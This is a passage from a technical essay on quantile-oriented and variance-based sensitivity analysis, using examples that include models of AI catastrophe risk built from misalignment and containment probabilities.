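Like a first-order index, filtering also misses inputs that matter only through their interaction. In the earlier example of two laboratories, the risk depends only on whether their safety standards match. Each laboratory uses each standard in half the high runs and half the low runs, so the comparison finds no difference. An analyst who relied on filtering alone could discard both inputs, even though each has a target Shapley effect of 50%.

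### Scoring functions and expected shortfall

Fissler and Pesenti build a broader family of indices by replacing the pinball loss in QOSA with other scoring functions. A scoring function penalises an estimate by comparing it with the outcome, and it suits a feature of Y if the true value of that feature always minimises the expected penalty.

Because many scoring functions can be used for the same quantile, Fissler and Pesenti recommend checking several. In one insurance example, 80% of claims are small and 20% are large, and the analyst wants the 90% quantile. With a logarithmic version of the loss, the index is 45% for the type of claim and 19% for the size of a large claim. With a version based on fourth powers, which gives much more weight to large amounts, the indices are 32% and 50%, which reverses the ranking.

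They also plot the index for a set of elementary penalties, one for each threshold θ. The penalty is α if only the outcome is above θ, 1 − α if only the stated number is, and zero otherwise. Adding these penalties over all thresholds gives the pinball loss. If one input has a higher index than another at every θ, it ranks higher under every scoring function for that quantile, so the analyst need not choose between scoring functions.

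Expected shortfall, the average of Y beyond the quantile, reflects how bad the tail is, but it has no suitable scoring function, as Gneiting proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains that expected shortfall fails a condition called convex level sets, which requires that if two distributions have the same value of a feature, every mixture of them has that value too. According to *On the properties of the Lambda value at risk* (2016), Osband showed in 1985 that every feature with a scoring function meets this condition.

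The expected penalty under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected penalties under its two parts. If stating 20% minimises the expected penalty under each part, it also minimises their average, so 20% is the best number to state under the mixture too.

Expected shortfall breaks this rule. Suppose Y is exactly 20% under one model, while under another it has a 2.5% chance of being 40% and is otherwise zero. At the 95% level, expected shortfall is 20% under both models. If each model is equally likely to be right, Y has a 1.25% chance of being 40% and a 50% chance of being 20%. The highest 5% of this mixture averages (1.25 × 40 + 3.75 × 20)/5 = 25%. A scoring function for expected shortfall would have to make 20% the best answer for each model but 25% the best answer for the mixture, which is impossible.

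Like expected shortfall, the variance has no scoring function, as *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) notes. Two distributions can have the same variance but different means, and mixing them produces a larger variance. Analysts still use variance-based Sobol indices. An analyst who cares about the average of the tail doesn't need a scoring function for expected shortfall either, because QOSA already measures how far that average falls.

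Fissler and Pesenti also propose a joint index for the quantile and expected shortfall, since scoring functions do exist for the pair. They compared it with the QOSA index on an insurance portfolio with four inputs at the 90% level. The joint indices were 56.5%, 12.1%, 0.2% and 38.4%, and the QOSA indices were 60.1%, 12.3%, 1.4% and 41.0%. Both indices ranked the inputs in the same order, so the joint index added little in this example.

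### The whole distribution and the choice of scale

Emanuele Borgonovo, who works on sensitivity analysis and decision-making, proposed a measure in 2007 that doesn't single out any part of the distribution. Kucherenko and Song write it as

δi = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xi)| dy ]

where f(y) is the density of Y and f(y | Xi) is its density for someone who knows Xi. Half the area between the two curves is the largest change that learning Xi makes to the probability of any event concerning Y, and δi averages this over the values of Xi. It is zero only if Y and Xi are independent. In the test model where X3 and X4 had first-order Sobol indices of zero, δ was 0.064 and 0.042.

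But δ doesn't show where in the distribution an input matters. In the earlier example where Y is normally 40%, one input could raise it by 30 points and another could lower it by as much. Both have a δ of 0.16. For the event that Y exceeds 40%, however, the first-order target index is 89% for the input that could raise Y and 1% for the one that could lower it.

Borgonovo's measure and the target indices share the advantage that taking the logarithm of Y changes neither, provided the analyst also takes the logarithm of the threshold. The target indices stay the same because log Y exceeds its 95% quantile in exactly the same runs as Y exceeds its own. Variance and QOSA indices depend on distances between values of Y, which the logarithm changes.

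Fissler and Pesenti illustrate this for variance with Y = exp(X1 + X2), where both inputs are independent standard normal variables. The same model shows what happens to first-order QOSA and target indices at the 95% level:

| Index of X1 | Calculated from Y | Calculated from log Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol | 27% | 50% |
| QOSA | 42% | 29% |
| Target, with the threshold at the 95% quantile | 20% | 20% |

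This makes target indices convenient for catastrophe probabilities, which analysts often plot on a logarithmic scale. But these indices count a probability just above the threshold the same as one near 100%. That is appropriate if a rule depends only on whether Y exceeds a limit. If the harm grows with Y, the index should depend on the scale, and the analyst should calculate QOSA from Y itself.

| Question | Measure | Unchanged by taking logarithms of Y? |
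|---|---|---|
| Which inputs account for the overall spread of Y? | Sobol indices and Shapley effects | No |
| Which inputs would most reduce the cost of misjudging a high quantile? | QOSA and QOSE | No |
| Which inputs determine whether Y exceeds a limit? | Target Sobol indices and target Shapley effects | Yes |
| Once Y exceeds the limit, which inputs determine how far? | Conditional sensitivity analysis, using variance | No |
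| How far would the stated quantile move if someone learned an input? | Kucherenko and Song's distances | No |
| Do high or low values of an input go with a high Y? | Monte Carlo filtering | Yes |
| Which inputs would most improve a joint forecast of the quantile and the average beyond it? | Fissler and Pesenti's joint index | No |
| Which inputs affect any part of the distribution? | Borgonovo's δ | Yes |

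## When tail and variance attributions disagree

Variance-based Shapley effects and quantile-oriented Shapley effects (QOSE) both divide 100% among the inputs, so an analyst can compare how they rank the inputs. In sums and products of independent inputs, the order depends on the shapes of the input distributions, especially on whether an input has rare values far above its mean. The order can reverse even when the inputs don't interact. It can also stay the same at every quantile level in a model dominated by interaction, even though a product of probabilities is very high only when all its factors are high.

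### A rule for two inputs

*The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026) treats variance and the gap between the tail average and the mean as measures of the same kind.

Let G be this gap for someone who knows neither of two inputs. Let G1 be the average gap that remains when only X1 is unknown, and G2 the average gap when only X2 is unknown. Learning X1 first closes G − G2, and learning it second closes G1. The QOSE of X1 is the average of these two amounts, divided by G:

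QOSE of X1 = 1/2 + (G1 − G2)/(2G)

X1 therefore ranks first whenever G1 is larger than G2. Interaction changes G, and so the size of the lead, but it can't change which input leads. The same is true of variance-based Shapley effects, where X1 leads by (V1 − V2)/Var(Y).

In a product of non-negative inputs, G1 is the mean of X2 multiplied by the gap between X1's own tail average and X1's mean. In a sum, G1 is just X1's own gap. An analyst can therefore work out the order from the two input distributions, without simulating Y:

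| Model | Variance: order inputs by | QOSE at level α: order inputs by |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | Standard deviation divided by mean | Tail average divided by mean |
| Sum of two inputs | Standard deviation | Tail average minus mean |

If both inputs have two equally likely values, the two columns always agree, because at any level of 50% or more an input's tail average exceeds its mean by one standard deviation. This is why containment ranked above misalignment on both measures in the earlier two-input model. The rankings can differ only if the inputs' distributions have different shapes.

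### Strong interaction without a reversal

Suppose Y is the product of two independent lognormal inputs whose logarithms have standard deviations of 1 and 2. Y has no upper limit, so it is better read as a rate, such as the expected number of serious AI incidents per year, than as a probability. The first input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 5 of its median, and the second has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 27.

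The squared coefficient of variation of a lognormal factor is exp(s²) − 1, where s is the standard deviation of its logarithm. This gives 1.72 for the first factor, 53.6 for the second, and 1.72 × 53.6 = 92.1 for their interaction. The interaction therefore accounts for 62% of the variance, so if interaction were enough to change the ranking, it should do so here.

| Measure | X1 (log standard deviation 1) | X2 (log standard deviation 2) |
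|---|---|---|
| Variance-based Shapley effect | 32% | 68% |
| QOSE at 50% | 36% | 64% |
| QOSE at 95% | 22% | 78% |
| QOSE at 99% | 19% | 81% |

The factors keep the same order even though their shares change. A short proof from the formulas of Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps shows that this holds for any number of independent lognormal factors.

The loss c(J) for a group J of unknown inputs is the mean of Y times L(sJ), where sJ² is the sum of the squared log standard deviations in the group. The function L defined earlier rises with s, because Φ is increasing. Now take two inputs, i and k, where k has the larger log standard deviation. Pairing up the groups in the Shapley formula gives the difference between their shares, before dividing by the full loss:

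φk − φi = Σ w(J) · [c(J with k) − c(J with i)]

The sum covers every group J that contains neither input, and the weights w(J) = |J|! (d − |J| − 2)!/(d − 1)! are all positive. Adding k to a group always gives a larger sum of squares than adding i does, so every bracket is positive and k has the larger share at every α.

The variance explained by a group is proportional to exp(sJ²) − 1, which also rises with the sum of squares, so ranking groups by variance gives the same order. Target Shapley effects also give this order at any threshold, because knowing the inputs in a group that contributes more of log Y's variance provides more information about whether Y exceeds the threshold.

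The argument also works for other distributions. If one non-negative input has a higher ratio of tail average to mean than another at every level, multiplying both by the same independent group of inputs preserves this ordering, so the brackets still can't be negative. In a product of any number of independent inputs, two inputs can therefore change places only if their ratios cross as α varies.

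X1's variance share (32%) is closer to its QOSE at the median than to its QOSE at 99%, even though variance depends heavily on draws far beyond the 99% quantile. About four draws in a million contribute half of the average of Y². In draws that extreme, both factors are usually high, and the Shapley value splits their large interaction equally.

### A rare high value in a product

A product can reverse its order when one input varies a lot from run to run and the other is usually steady but occasionally much higher. Let A be the chance that an advanced AI system is misaligned, equally likely to be 2% or 20%. Let B be the chance that nobody contains a misaligned system, which is 40% with probability 95% and 100% with probability 5%. The rare value represents the possibility that containment never works. Y = A · B then has four possible values:

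| A | B | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 47.5% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 40% | 0.8% | 47.5% |

The squared coefficients of variation are 0.669 for A and 0.092 for B, and their product is 0.062. Interaction therefore accounts for only 7.5% of the variance, and the variance-based Shapley effects are 85% for A and 15% for B.

At the 95% level, half the values in the top 5% of the distribution are 20% and half are 8%, so the tail average is 14%. The mean is 4.73%, so the gap between them is 9.27 percentage points. If only B is unknown, its tail average is 57 points above its mean. Multiplying this by the mean of A gives an average gap of 0.11 × 57 = 6.27 points. If only A is unknown, the average gap is 0.43 × 9 = 3.87 points. The QOSE is therefore 1/2 + (3.87 − 6.27)/(2 × 9.27) = 37% for A and 63% for B.

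| Measure | A, misalignment | B, failure to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-based Shapley effect | 85% | 15% |
| QOSE at 50% | 96% | 4% |
| QOSE at 90% | 57% | 43% |
| QOSE at 95% | 37% | 63% |
| QOSE at 99% | 42% | 58% |
| Target Shapley effect, Y above 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Target Shapley effect, Y above 10% | 27% | 73% |
| Absolute quantile distance at 95%, rescaled | 86% | 14% |
| Absolute quantile distance at 99%, rescaled | 44% | 56% |

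The rule for two inputs explains the reversal. A's tail average is 1.82 times its mean at every level from 50% upwards, because its high value is common. B's ratio is 1.07 at the median but rises to 1.63 at 90% and 2.33 at 95%, as its rare high value fills more of the tail. The two ratios cross at about the 92% level. Variance ranks A first because A is uncertain in every run, whereas B differs from its usual value in only one run in twenty.

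B's share exceeds A's by less at 99% than at 95%. The gap for B alone exceeds the gap for A alone by 2.40 points at both levels, but the full gap grows from 9.27 points at 95% to 15.27 points at 99%, where the top of the distribution consists only of cases in which Y is 20%. Those cases occur only when both inputs are high, and this interaction moves the shares closer to 50% without changing their order.

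This sensitivity to the level is awkward for anyone who chooses 90% or 95% out of habit. Malandii and Uryasev (2026), in *Biased Mean Quadrangle and Applications*, offer another way to choose the level. They prove that, under mild conditions, each margin above the mean corresponds to a quantile level, so the analyst can specify a margin in the units of Y, such as $10 billion more than the expected loss. A margin is easier to explain to a policymaker, but it doesn't always determine a single level when Y has only a few possible values. In this example, a margin of 3.27 points above the mean gives 8%, which is the quantile at every level from just above 50% up to 97.5%. Over that range, the QOSE of A falls from 96% to 37% and then rises to 42%.

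### Why the tail measures disagree with each other

The target Shapley effects depend only on whether Y exceeds the 10% threshold, which happens only if both inputs are high (probability 2.5%). Learning that B is high raises this probability to 50%, while learning that A is high raises it only to 5%. B alone therefore explains 48.7% of the variance of the yes-or-no output, and A alone explains 2.6%. The remaining 48.7% comes from their interaction, and splitting it equally gives A a total of 27% and B 73%.

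Monteiro and colleagues warn that an ordinary sensitivity analysis of Y may not explain why a failure occurs. This example supports their warning if failure means exceeding 10%, because the variance shares rank the inputs in the wrong order. If failure means exceeding 5%, it occurs exactly when A is 20%, so A's target effect is 100% and the variance shares rank the inputs correctly.

*Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, a 2018 paper, argues that the sensitivity of a quantile is harder to interpret than the sensitivity of an event's occurrence. The question "which inputs decide whether the risk exceeds 10%?" is indeed easy to understand, but the analyst needs a good reason for choosing 10%. Without one, the analyst could report that misalignment accounts for all of the result or about a quarter of it, depending on an arbitrary threshold.

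The distance-based indices of Kucherenko and Song measure how far a chosen quantile of Y moves, on average, when an input's value is learned. The 95% quantile is 8%. Learning A either leaves it there or lowers it to 0.8%, an average movement of 3.6 percentage points. Learning B leaves it at 8% in 19 cases out of 20 and raises it to 20% in the other, an average of 0.6 points. A therefore accounts for 86% of the total movement and B for 14%. The 99% quantile is 20%. Learning A moves it by 9 points on average, because it falls to 2% half the time. Learning B moves it by 11.4 points, because it falls to 8% in 19 cases out of 20. B's share at this level is 56%, so the 86/14 split at the 95% level is not evidence that containment hardly affects the tail.

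The 95% figures also depend on how the quantile is defined. Kucherenko and Song define it as the smallest value that the variable stays at or below with probability at least α, so B's 95% quantile is 40%. At any level slightly above 95%, B's quantile is 100%, and the split jumps from 86/14 to 94/6. QOSE has no such jump, because the pinball loss is the same for every value that qualifies as the quantile. Squaring the distances causes another problem by reversing the ranking at 99%, where the squared version gives A 54% and B 46% but the absolute version ranks B higher.

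### The effect of scale

Taking the logarithm of Y changes both variance shares and QOSE, so it also changes how they compare. In the lognormal example, log Y is the earlier sum of two normal variables, whose QOSE are the same at every level:

| Output analysed | Variance share of X1 | QOSE of X1 at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 32% | 22% |
| log Y | 20% | 28% |

The inputs rank in the same order for Y and log Y. For Y, the less uncertain input's share of the variance is larger than its 95% QOSE, but for log Y it is smaller.

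In the misalignment and containment example, taking logarithms removes the reversal, so A leads on both variance share and QOSE. A's two values differ by a factor of 10 and B's by a factor of 2.5. A accounts for 97% of the variance of log Y and B for 3%. The QOSE for log Y are 59% for A and 41% for B at the 95% level, and 57% and 43% at the 99% level. For Y itself, B has the larger QOSE at both levels because its high value is a larger multiple of its mean, even though its two values are closer together.

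An analyst who works with log Y because it makes a better graph could easily miss the reversal, even though expected harm depends on Y itself.

### A reversal without interaction

Suppose catastrophe can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, so their probabilities add. The risk from the first, A, is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. The risk from the second, B, has a 90% chance of being 0% and a 10% chance of being 10%. The total risk is Y = A + B, so neither input changes the effect of the other.

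The variance of A is 25 squared percentage points and that of B is 9, so A accounts for 25/34 = 74% of the total variance and B for 9/34 = 26%. Because A and B don't interact, the first-order Sobol indices, total Sobol indices and Shapley effects all equal these shares.

At the 99% level, the tail average of Y is 20% and its mean is 6%, a gap of 14 points. A's tail average is 5 points above its mean and B's is 9 points above, so A's QOSE is 5/14 = 36% and B's is 9/14 = 64%. Each input can add at most 10 points, but A adds 5 on average and B adds only 1, so a high value of B raises Y further above its mean.

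| Level α | QOSE of A | QOSE of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 28% | 72% |
| 95% | 36% | 64% |
| 99% | 36% | 64% |

The ranking of the two inputs reverses at a level of about 83%, where both have a tail average 5 points above their mean. At high levels, the other tail measures also give the new ranking. For Y above 15%, the target Shapley effects are 29% and 71%. At the 99% level, the absolute distances give 36% and 64%, the same as the QOSE.

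This example also helps with a puzzle that Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps left open, which is why total QOSA indices can exceed first-order ones in a model without interaction. For a sum of two inputs, the difference between an input's total and first-order index is

(G1 + G2 − G)/G

At the 90% level, the separate gaps are 5 and 9 points but the gap for Y is only 9, so the difference is 5/9, or 56%. The worst tenth of A's distribution and the worst tenth of B's rarely coincide, so the tail of the sum is less extreme than the two tails added together, an effect insurers call diversification. At 95% and above, the highest part of Y's distribution contains only cases where both inputs are high, so the gaps add exactly and the two indices are equal.

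Fort and colleagues' model is the difference of two exponential inputs, each with a Sobol index of 50%. At the 95% level, however, the QOSE are 81% for the added input and 19% for the subtracted one. Kucherenko and Song extended the model to four exponential inputs, two added and two subtracted. All four have a Sobol index of 25% and the same value, 0.197, on Borgonovo's measure of influence over the whole distribution. But by the distance-based indices, the added inputs matter more at high quantile levels and the subtracted ones at low levels.

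### Reversals in published examples

Not every model tested shows large reversals. Kucherenko and Song analysed a sum of ten products, built from seven lognormal inputs, from earlier work on fault trees. Interactions accounted for about 9% of the variance. First-order and total Sobol indices, Borgonovo's measure and the distance-based indices all ranked the inputs in the same order, and the distance-based shares hardly varied with the quantile level.

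In their roof-truss example, which models how far a roof bends under load, the cross-sectional area and stiffness of the steel bars swap third and fourth place between the variance-based and distance-based rankings. This swap is estimation error. The two inputs must be equally important, because the formula uses only their product and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6% of the mean. In a third example, a model of metal fatigue at high temperatures, the rankings were the same.

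Kucherenko and Song suggest that quantile-based measures are especially useful when the output is highly skewed or has a fat tail. That is reasonable advice about where to look, but skewness doesn't mean that the ranking of the inputs will change. The inputs to the lognormal product keep the same ranking at every level even though the product is extremely skewed. The ranking does reverse for A + B above, although its distribution is only moderately skewed.

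The ranking of inputs can also change between two high quantile levels. A single "tail ranking" would be misleading for the bond-price model studied by Maume-Deschamps and Niang, because volatility ranks first at the 90% level, but the speed at which the interest rate returns to its long-run average ranks first at 99%. The first-order QOSA index for that speed rises from 11% at the 90% level to 47% at 99%, where the index for volatility is 40%. The index for the long-run average rises from almost zero to 26%.

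### The limit as α approaches 100%

If Y has a maximum, its tail average approaches that maximum as α approaches 100%. Malandii and Uryasev build this limit into their definition of the tail average. The limit leads to simple formulas for the QOSE at extreme levels.

When only the inputs in group J are unknown, the tail average becomes the highest value Y can reach given the other inputs. The remaining gap is therefore the average of that conditional maximum, minus the mean of Y. Let Mi be the maximum of input i and mi its mean. For a product of independent non-negative inputs, the gap for group J becomes

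E[Y] · (Π Mj/mj − 1)

where the product covers the inputs in J. Replacing one input in a group with another raises this gap exactly when the new input has a higher ratio of maximum to mean. By the pairing argument used for lognormal factors, the inputs rank by Mi/mi, which measures how far each input's mean falls below its maximum.

The variance explained by group J has almost the same form:

E[Y]² · (Π (1 + aj) − 1)

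Here aj is the squared coefficient of variation of input j. Both attributions combine the inputs through the same kind of product, and interactions affect both in the same way. Their rankings of the inputs differ only when ranking by Mi/mi gives a different order from ranking by ai.

With two inputs and ratios r1 and r2, the limiting QOSE of the first is

1/2 + (r1 − r2)/(2(r1r2 − 1))

For misalignment and containment the ratios are 1.82 and 2.33, which gives the 42% and 58% found at 99%. The split stays at these values from 97.5% upwards, because both inputs are at their maximum in 2.5% of cases. For a sum, the gaps simply add, and the limiting share of input i is

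(Mi − mi) / Σ (Mj − mj)

This is 5/14 for A in the second example, and it applies from the 95% level upwards.

In more complicated models, the limit depends on the shape of an input's effect on Y as well as the shape of its own distribution. The Ishigami function, a common test case in sensitivity analysis, is

Y = sin X1 + 7 sin² X2 + 0.1 X3⁴ sin X1

where all three inputs are uniform between −π and π. Kucherenko and Song found that their indices ranked the inputs in the same order as first-order Sobol indices between the 6% and 96% levels, but not at more extreme ones. The variance-based Shapley effects are 44% for X1, 44% for X2 and 12% for X3. In the limit, the QOSE are 37%, 25% and 38%, so X3 moves from last place to first. X2 can raise Y by at most 3.5 above its average, whereas X1 and X3 together can raise it by 10.7. X3 has no effect on the mean of Y by itself, so in this model interaction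 does contribute to the reversal.

Inputs without a maximum behave differently. In Fort and colleagues' example, the added exponential input has no upper limit, but the subtracted one can raise Y by at most 1 above its average. The QOSE of the added input is 87% at the 99% level and approaches 100% as the level rises. In the lognormal product, neither factor has an upper limit, and both shares approach 50%, but too slowly for that limit to be of practical use. The share of the less uncertain factor is 19% at the 99.9% level and only 21% at 99.99%.

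The limit can also mislead when every input is a probability with a fitted Beta distribution, as in SaferAI's method. Any Beta distribution on the full range from 0 to 1 has a maximum of 100%, however confident the expert is. The ratio Mi/mi is then 1/mi, so the limiting order depends only on the means. Suppose one input is uniform between 0% and 100%, while another has a mean of 10% and a 95% interval of about 8% to 12%. The limiting QOSE are 29% for the first and 71% for the second, although the second is known almost exactly. At the 95% level, the first input's tail average is 1.95 times its mean and the second's is about 1.2 times, so the first ranks well ahead. As α approaches 100% in such a model, the attribution depends less on the uncertainty the experts reported and more on the type of distribution the analyst chose to represent it.

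## Inputs that are correlated across experts

All the inputs in the last section were independent, but judgements about AI seldom are. Someone who thinks alignment is hard often thinks containment is hard too, and both may in fact be hard for the same reason. When inputs tend to be high together, very high values of Y become more common, and it's harder to say which input produced them.

### Shared causes and shared outlooks

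Some inputs are correlated because they are causally linked in the world. For example, an attacker's skill affects several steps of a cyberattack. More people will also attempt an attack if it is likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues leave this link out of their models. The economist behind the 2022 simulation suggested that if the first advanced AI were a simulated human brain, this might affect both when it arrived and how easy it was to align.

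Inputs are also correlated because a generally optimistic person gives low answers to several questions. The economist called the simulation method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" but judged the correlations in the survey too weak to change the conclusions.

Low answers in the survey seem to cluster within respondents. Ten of the 42 respondents gave all 19 of the answers below 10%, and three of them gave at least three each. If those 19 answers had been scattered at random among the roughly 250 in the survey, about 16 people would have given at least one, and probably nobody would have given three.

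One reader of the essay suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers together as a check. The mean of these products was 17.3%, compared with 9.6% in the simulation. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gives 9.7%, the expected mean if the answers were independent. Missing answers make the comparison inexact, but dependence between answers seems to raise the mean by more than half.

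### One expert per run, or a new one for each step

The 2022 simulation combined inputs from different respondents within each run, whereas SaferAI's method uses one expert per run. SaferAI's result is therefore an equally weighted mixture of the experts' individual distributions of Y.

Suppose one of two experts gives 30% for all six steps and the other gives 90%. Picking an expert separately for each step reproduces the earlier table of 64 combinations. Using the same expert for the whole run leaves only the two extreme combinations.

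| | New expert for each step | One expert per run |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of Y | 4.7% | 26.6% |
| 95% quantile of Y | 17.7% | 53.1% |
| Chance that Y exceeds 50% | 1.6% | 50% |

The better procedure depends on why the experts disagree. If learning that the pessimist was wrong about the first step would make an analyst distrust the pessimist's other five answers, each run should take all six answers from one expert. If it would make no difference, it is reasonable to draw the expert separately for each step. Most people would probably trust the other answers somewhat less, so the right figures lie between the two columns.

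Separate draws can also combine answers that rest on different assumptions, because each answer is conditional on the earlier steps and experts imagine those steps differently. In discussing how finely to divide a model, Murray and colleagues warn that such a combination may not describe any coherent scenario.

Using one expert per run can still miss dependence between that expert's own estimates. An expert may be unsure whether alignment is hard, but confident that if it is, containment will be hard too. The method draws the two values independently from the expert's ranges unless the modeller adds a common cause for both.

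The upper tail can also depend on very few people. In a panel of nine, each expert supplies 11% of the runs, so the highest 5% may come entirely from the most pessimistic expert.

### Why Sobol and QOSA indices stop working as shares

In the earlier lognormal example, Y is the product of two factors whose logarithms, X1 and X2, have standard deviations of 1 and 2. To see how correlation affects attribution, suppose X1 and X2 now have a correlation of 0.75.

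The variance of log Y, which is the sum X1 + X2, is 1 + 4 + 2 × 0.75 × 1 × 2 = 8. It would be 5 if the inputs were uncorrelated, and the extra 3 doesn't belong to either input alone. A rise of one unit in X1 predicts a rise of 1.5 in X2, so learning X1 also gives a good deal of information about X2. The first-order Sobol indices are 78% for X1 and 95% for X2, a total of 173%. Subtracting that total from 100% to find the interaction gives −73%, although a sum has no interaction.

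The total Sobol indices have the opposite problem. They count only the variance that remains from one input when the other is known, which is 5% of the total for X1 and 22% for X2. Il Idrissi and colleagues picture the variance shared by the inputs as the overlap between two circles, which some measures count twice and others leave out. Here the overlap is 73% of the variance. Shapley effects give half of it to each input, which brings the shares to 42% for X1 and 58% for X2.

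QOSA indices for Y behave in the same way. At the 95% level they are:

| Correlation | Index | X1 | X2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First-order QOSA | 12.5% | 68.9% | 81.4% |
| 0 | QOSE | 21.8% | 78.2% | 100% |
| 0 | Total QOSA | 31.1% | 87.5% | 118.6% |
| 0.75 | First-order QOSA | 61.1% | 86.4% | 147.5% |
| 0.75 | QOSE | 37.3% | 62.7% | 100% |
| 0.75 | Total QOSA | 13.6% | 38.9% | 52.5% |

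Shapley shares still add up to 100% when the inputs are dependent, because learning the inputs one at a time, in any order, reduces the expected loss by amounts that add up to the whole loss. The earlier result that no reduction can be negative also holds for dependent inputs.

The other indices remain useful as measures of information, but they can't be treated as shares of a whole. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps suggest reading the first-order index as an input's influence including its dependence on other inputs, and the total index as its influence without that dependence. A government that can commission only one study should still look at the first-order QOSA index, because a study of X1 would also reveal something about X2.

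### How correlation changes the shares

The formulas for lognormal outputs give the QOSE for any correlation ρ. With ρ = 0.75, the standard deviation of log Y is √8 = 2.83. Knowing X2 leaves a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.75²) = 0.66, and knowing X1 leaves 1.32. The QOSE of X1 at the 95% level is then

1/2 + [L(0.66) − L(1.32)] / (2 · L(2.83)) = 1/2 + (0.113 − 0.324)/(2 × 0.832) = 37%

| Correlation | QOSE of X1 at 95% | Variance-based Shapley effect of X1 |
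|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 32% |

Both measures approach 50% as the correlation approaches 1, because knowing one input then means knowing the other. As the correlation increases, the QOSE of X1 rises steadily, but the variance share of X1 falls at first. At a correlation of 0.75, learning X2 alone removes 65% of the variance of Y, up from 36% with no correlation. Learning X1 alone removes 17%, up from 1%, so the gap between the two inputs widens from 35 to 48 percentage points.

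X1 matters less for the tail than for the variance when the inputs are independent, but more when their correlation is 0.75. An analyst who guessed the correlation wrongly could therefore get this comparison backwards. The correlation also raises the 95% quantile of Y from about 40 to about 105 times its median.

### Credit for an input that the formula never uses

Shapley shares can credit an input that has no effect on Y. *Proportional marginal effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) discusses an example known as "Shapley's joke". Y equals X1, which is normally distributed, and X2 doesn't appear in the formula but has correlation ρ with X1. The variance-based Shapley effect of X2 is ρ²/2, or 28% for a correlation of 0.75. QOSE has the same problem, though less severely. The formula for normal outputs gives X2 a share of (1 − √(1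 − ρ²))/2, or 17% for the same correlation, at every quantile level.

Any share of the variance assigned to an unused input is subtracted from the share of the input it is correlated with. In an example from Clouvel and colleagues, Y is the sum of two inputs with equal variances, and a third input, which is not in the formula, has correlation ρ with the first. The third input's share of the variance is ρ²/4, and the first input's share falls from 50% to 50% − ρ²/4. An analyst can therefore make an input look less important by adding irrelevant inputs that are correlated with it.

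Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the analysis. Suppose a risk model includes the difficulty of alignment but not the date when advanced AI arrives, and experts who expect an early date also expect alignment to be hard. If the two really are linked, evidence about the date is evidence about the risk, so the date deserves some credit as information but none as a policy target, because changing it wouldn't change this model's output.

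Herin and colleagues propose proportional marginal effects, the proportional rule mentioned earlier that starts from the total effects. For two inputs with total Sobol indices ST1 and ST2, the two rules are

Shapley effect of X1 = ST1 + (1 − ST1 − ST2)/2
Proportional marginal effect of X1 = ST1/(ST1 + ST2)

An input outside the formula has a total index of zero, and therefore a proportional share of zero, because the other inputs fully determine Y. With more inputs, the rule averages over all orders in which the inputs could be learned, as the Shapley value does, but gives more weight to orders in which the inputs learned first explain most of the variance. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) extends the guarantee to any number of inputs, so that every input gets a positive share except those not needed in the formula, which get zero.

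The same rule works with the pinball loss if total QOSA indices replace the Sobol indices. In the lognormal example, it gives 26% to X1 and 74% to X2 at the 95% level, whether the correlation is 0 or 0.75. The rise in X1's QOSE from 22% to 37% therefore depends heavily on splitting the overlap equally.

The proportional rule lacks a property called grouping, under which highly correlated inputs get similar shares. Herin and colleagues consider Y = X1 + 10·X2 + X3, where all three inputs have the same variance and only X2 and X3 are correlated. As that correlation approaches 1, the Shapley effects of X2 and X3 both approach 49.6%. Their proportional shares approach 98.2% and 1.0%, even though the two inputs are almost indistinguishable. This split is sensible if the analyst trusts the coefficient of 10, but it is risky in an AI model, where the formula is often as uncertain as the inputs.

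In practice the proportional rule separates correlated inputs much more sharply than Shapley effects do. Clouvel and colleagues tested both on a model of an optical filter with 13 layers, whose manufacturing errors have a correlation of 0.95. The Shapley effects ranged only from 5.8% to 10.9%, while the proportional shares ranged from 2.1% to 23.4%. Seven layers had proportional shares below 5%, and dropping them reduced the accuracy of a fast statistical approximation to the model only from 99.5% to 98.8%. This is good evidence that the rule helps to simplify a model, but weaker evidence that the dropped layers have little effect, because their errors are so highly correlated with those of the remaining layers that the approximation can predict the output without them.

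### Inputs that move together only at extremes

A correlation coefficient summarises how two inputs move together over their whole ranges, so it can miss a link that appears only at the top. Suppose A and B are each 20% with probability 47.5%, 60% with probability 47.5%, and 80% with probability 5%. Compare independent inputs with this joint distribution:

| A | B | Probability | Y = A · B |
|---|---|---|---|
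| 80% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 60% | 60% | 19% | 36% |
| 60% | 20% | 28.5% | 12% |
| 20% | 60% | 28.5% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 19% | 4% |

In this table, whenever one of A and B is at 80%, so is the other. Their correlation is still exactly zero, because a slight tendency to move in opposite directions at ordinary values offsets this. The mean of Y is 17.6%, the same as for independent inputs. But because the high values occur together, Y exceeds 50% with probability 5%, compared with 0.25% if the inputs were independent, and its 99% quantile is 64% instead of 48%.

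The correlation also changes the value of research. Each input's first-order QOSA index at the 95% level is 82%, compared with 49% when the inputs are independent, because learning the value of either one reveals whether the worst case applies. By symmetry, the two QOSE are each 50% in both versions, so they don't reflect this difference.

Statisticians call this tail dependence. They measure it by taking the probability that one input is above its α-quantile, given that the other is above its own, and finding the limit as α approaches 100%. If the limit is above zero, the inputs have upper tail dependence.

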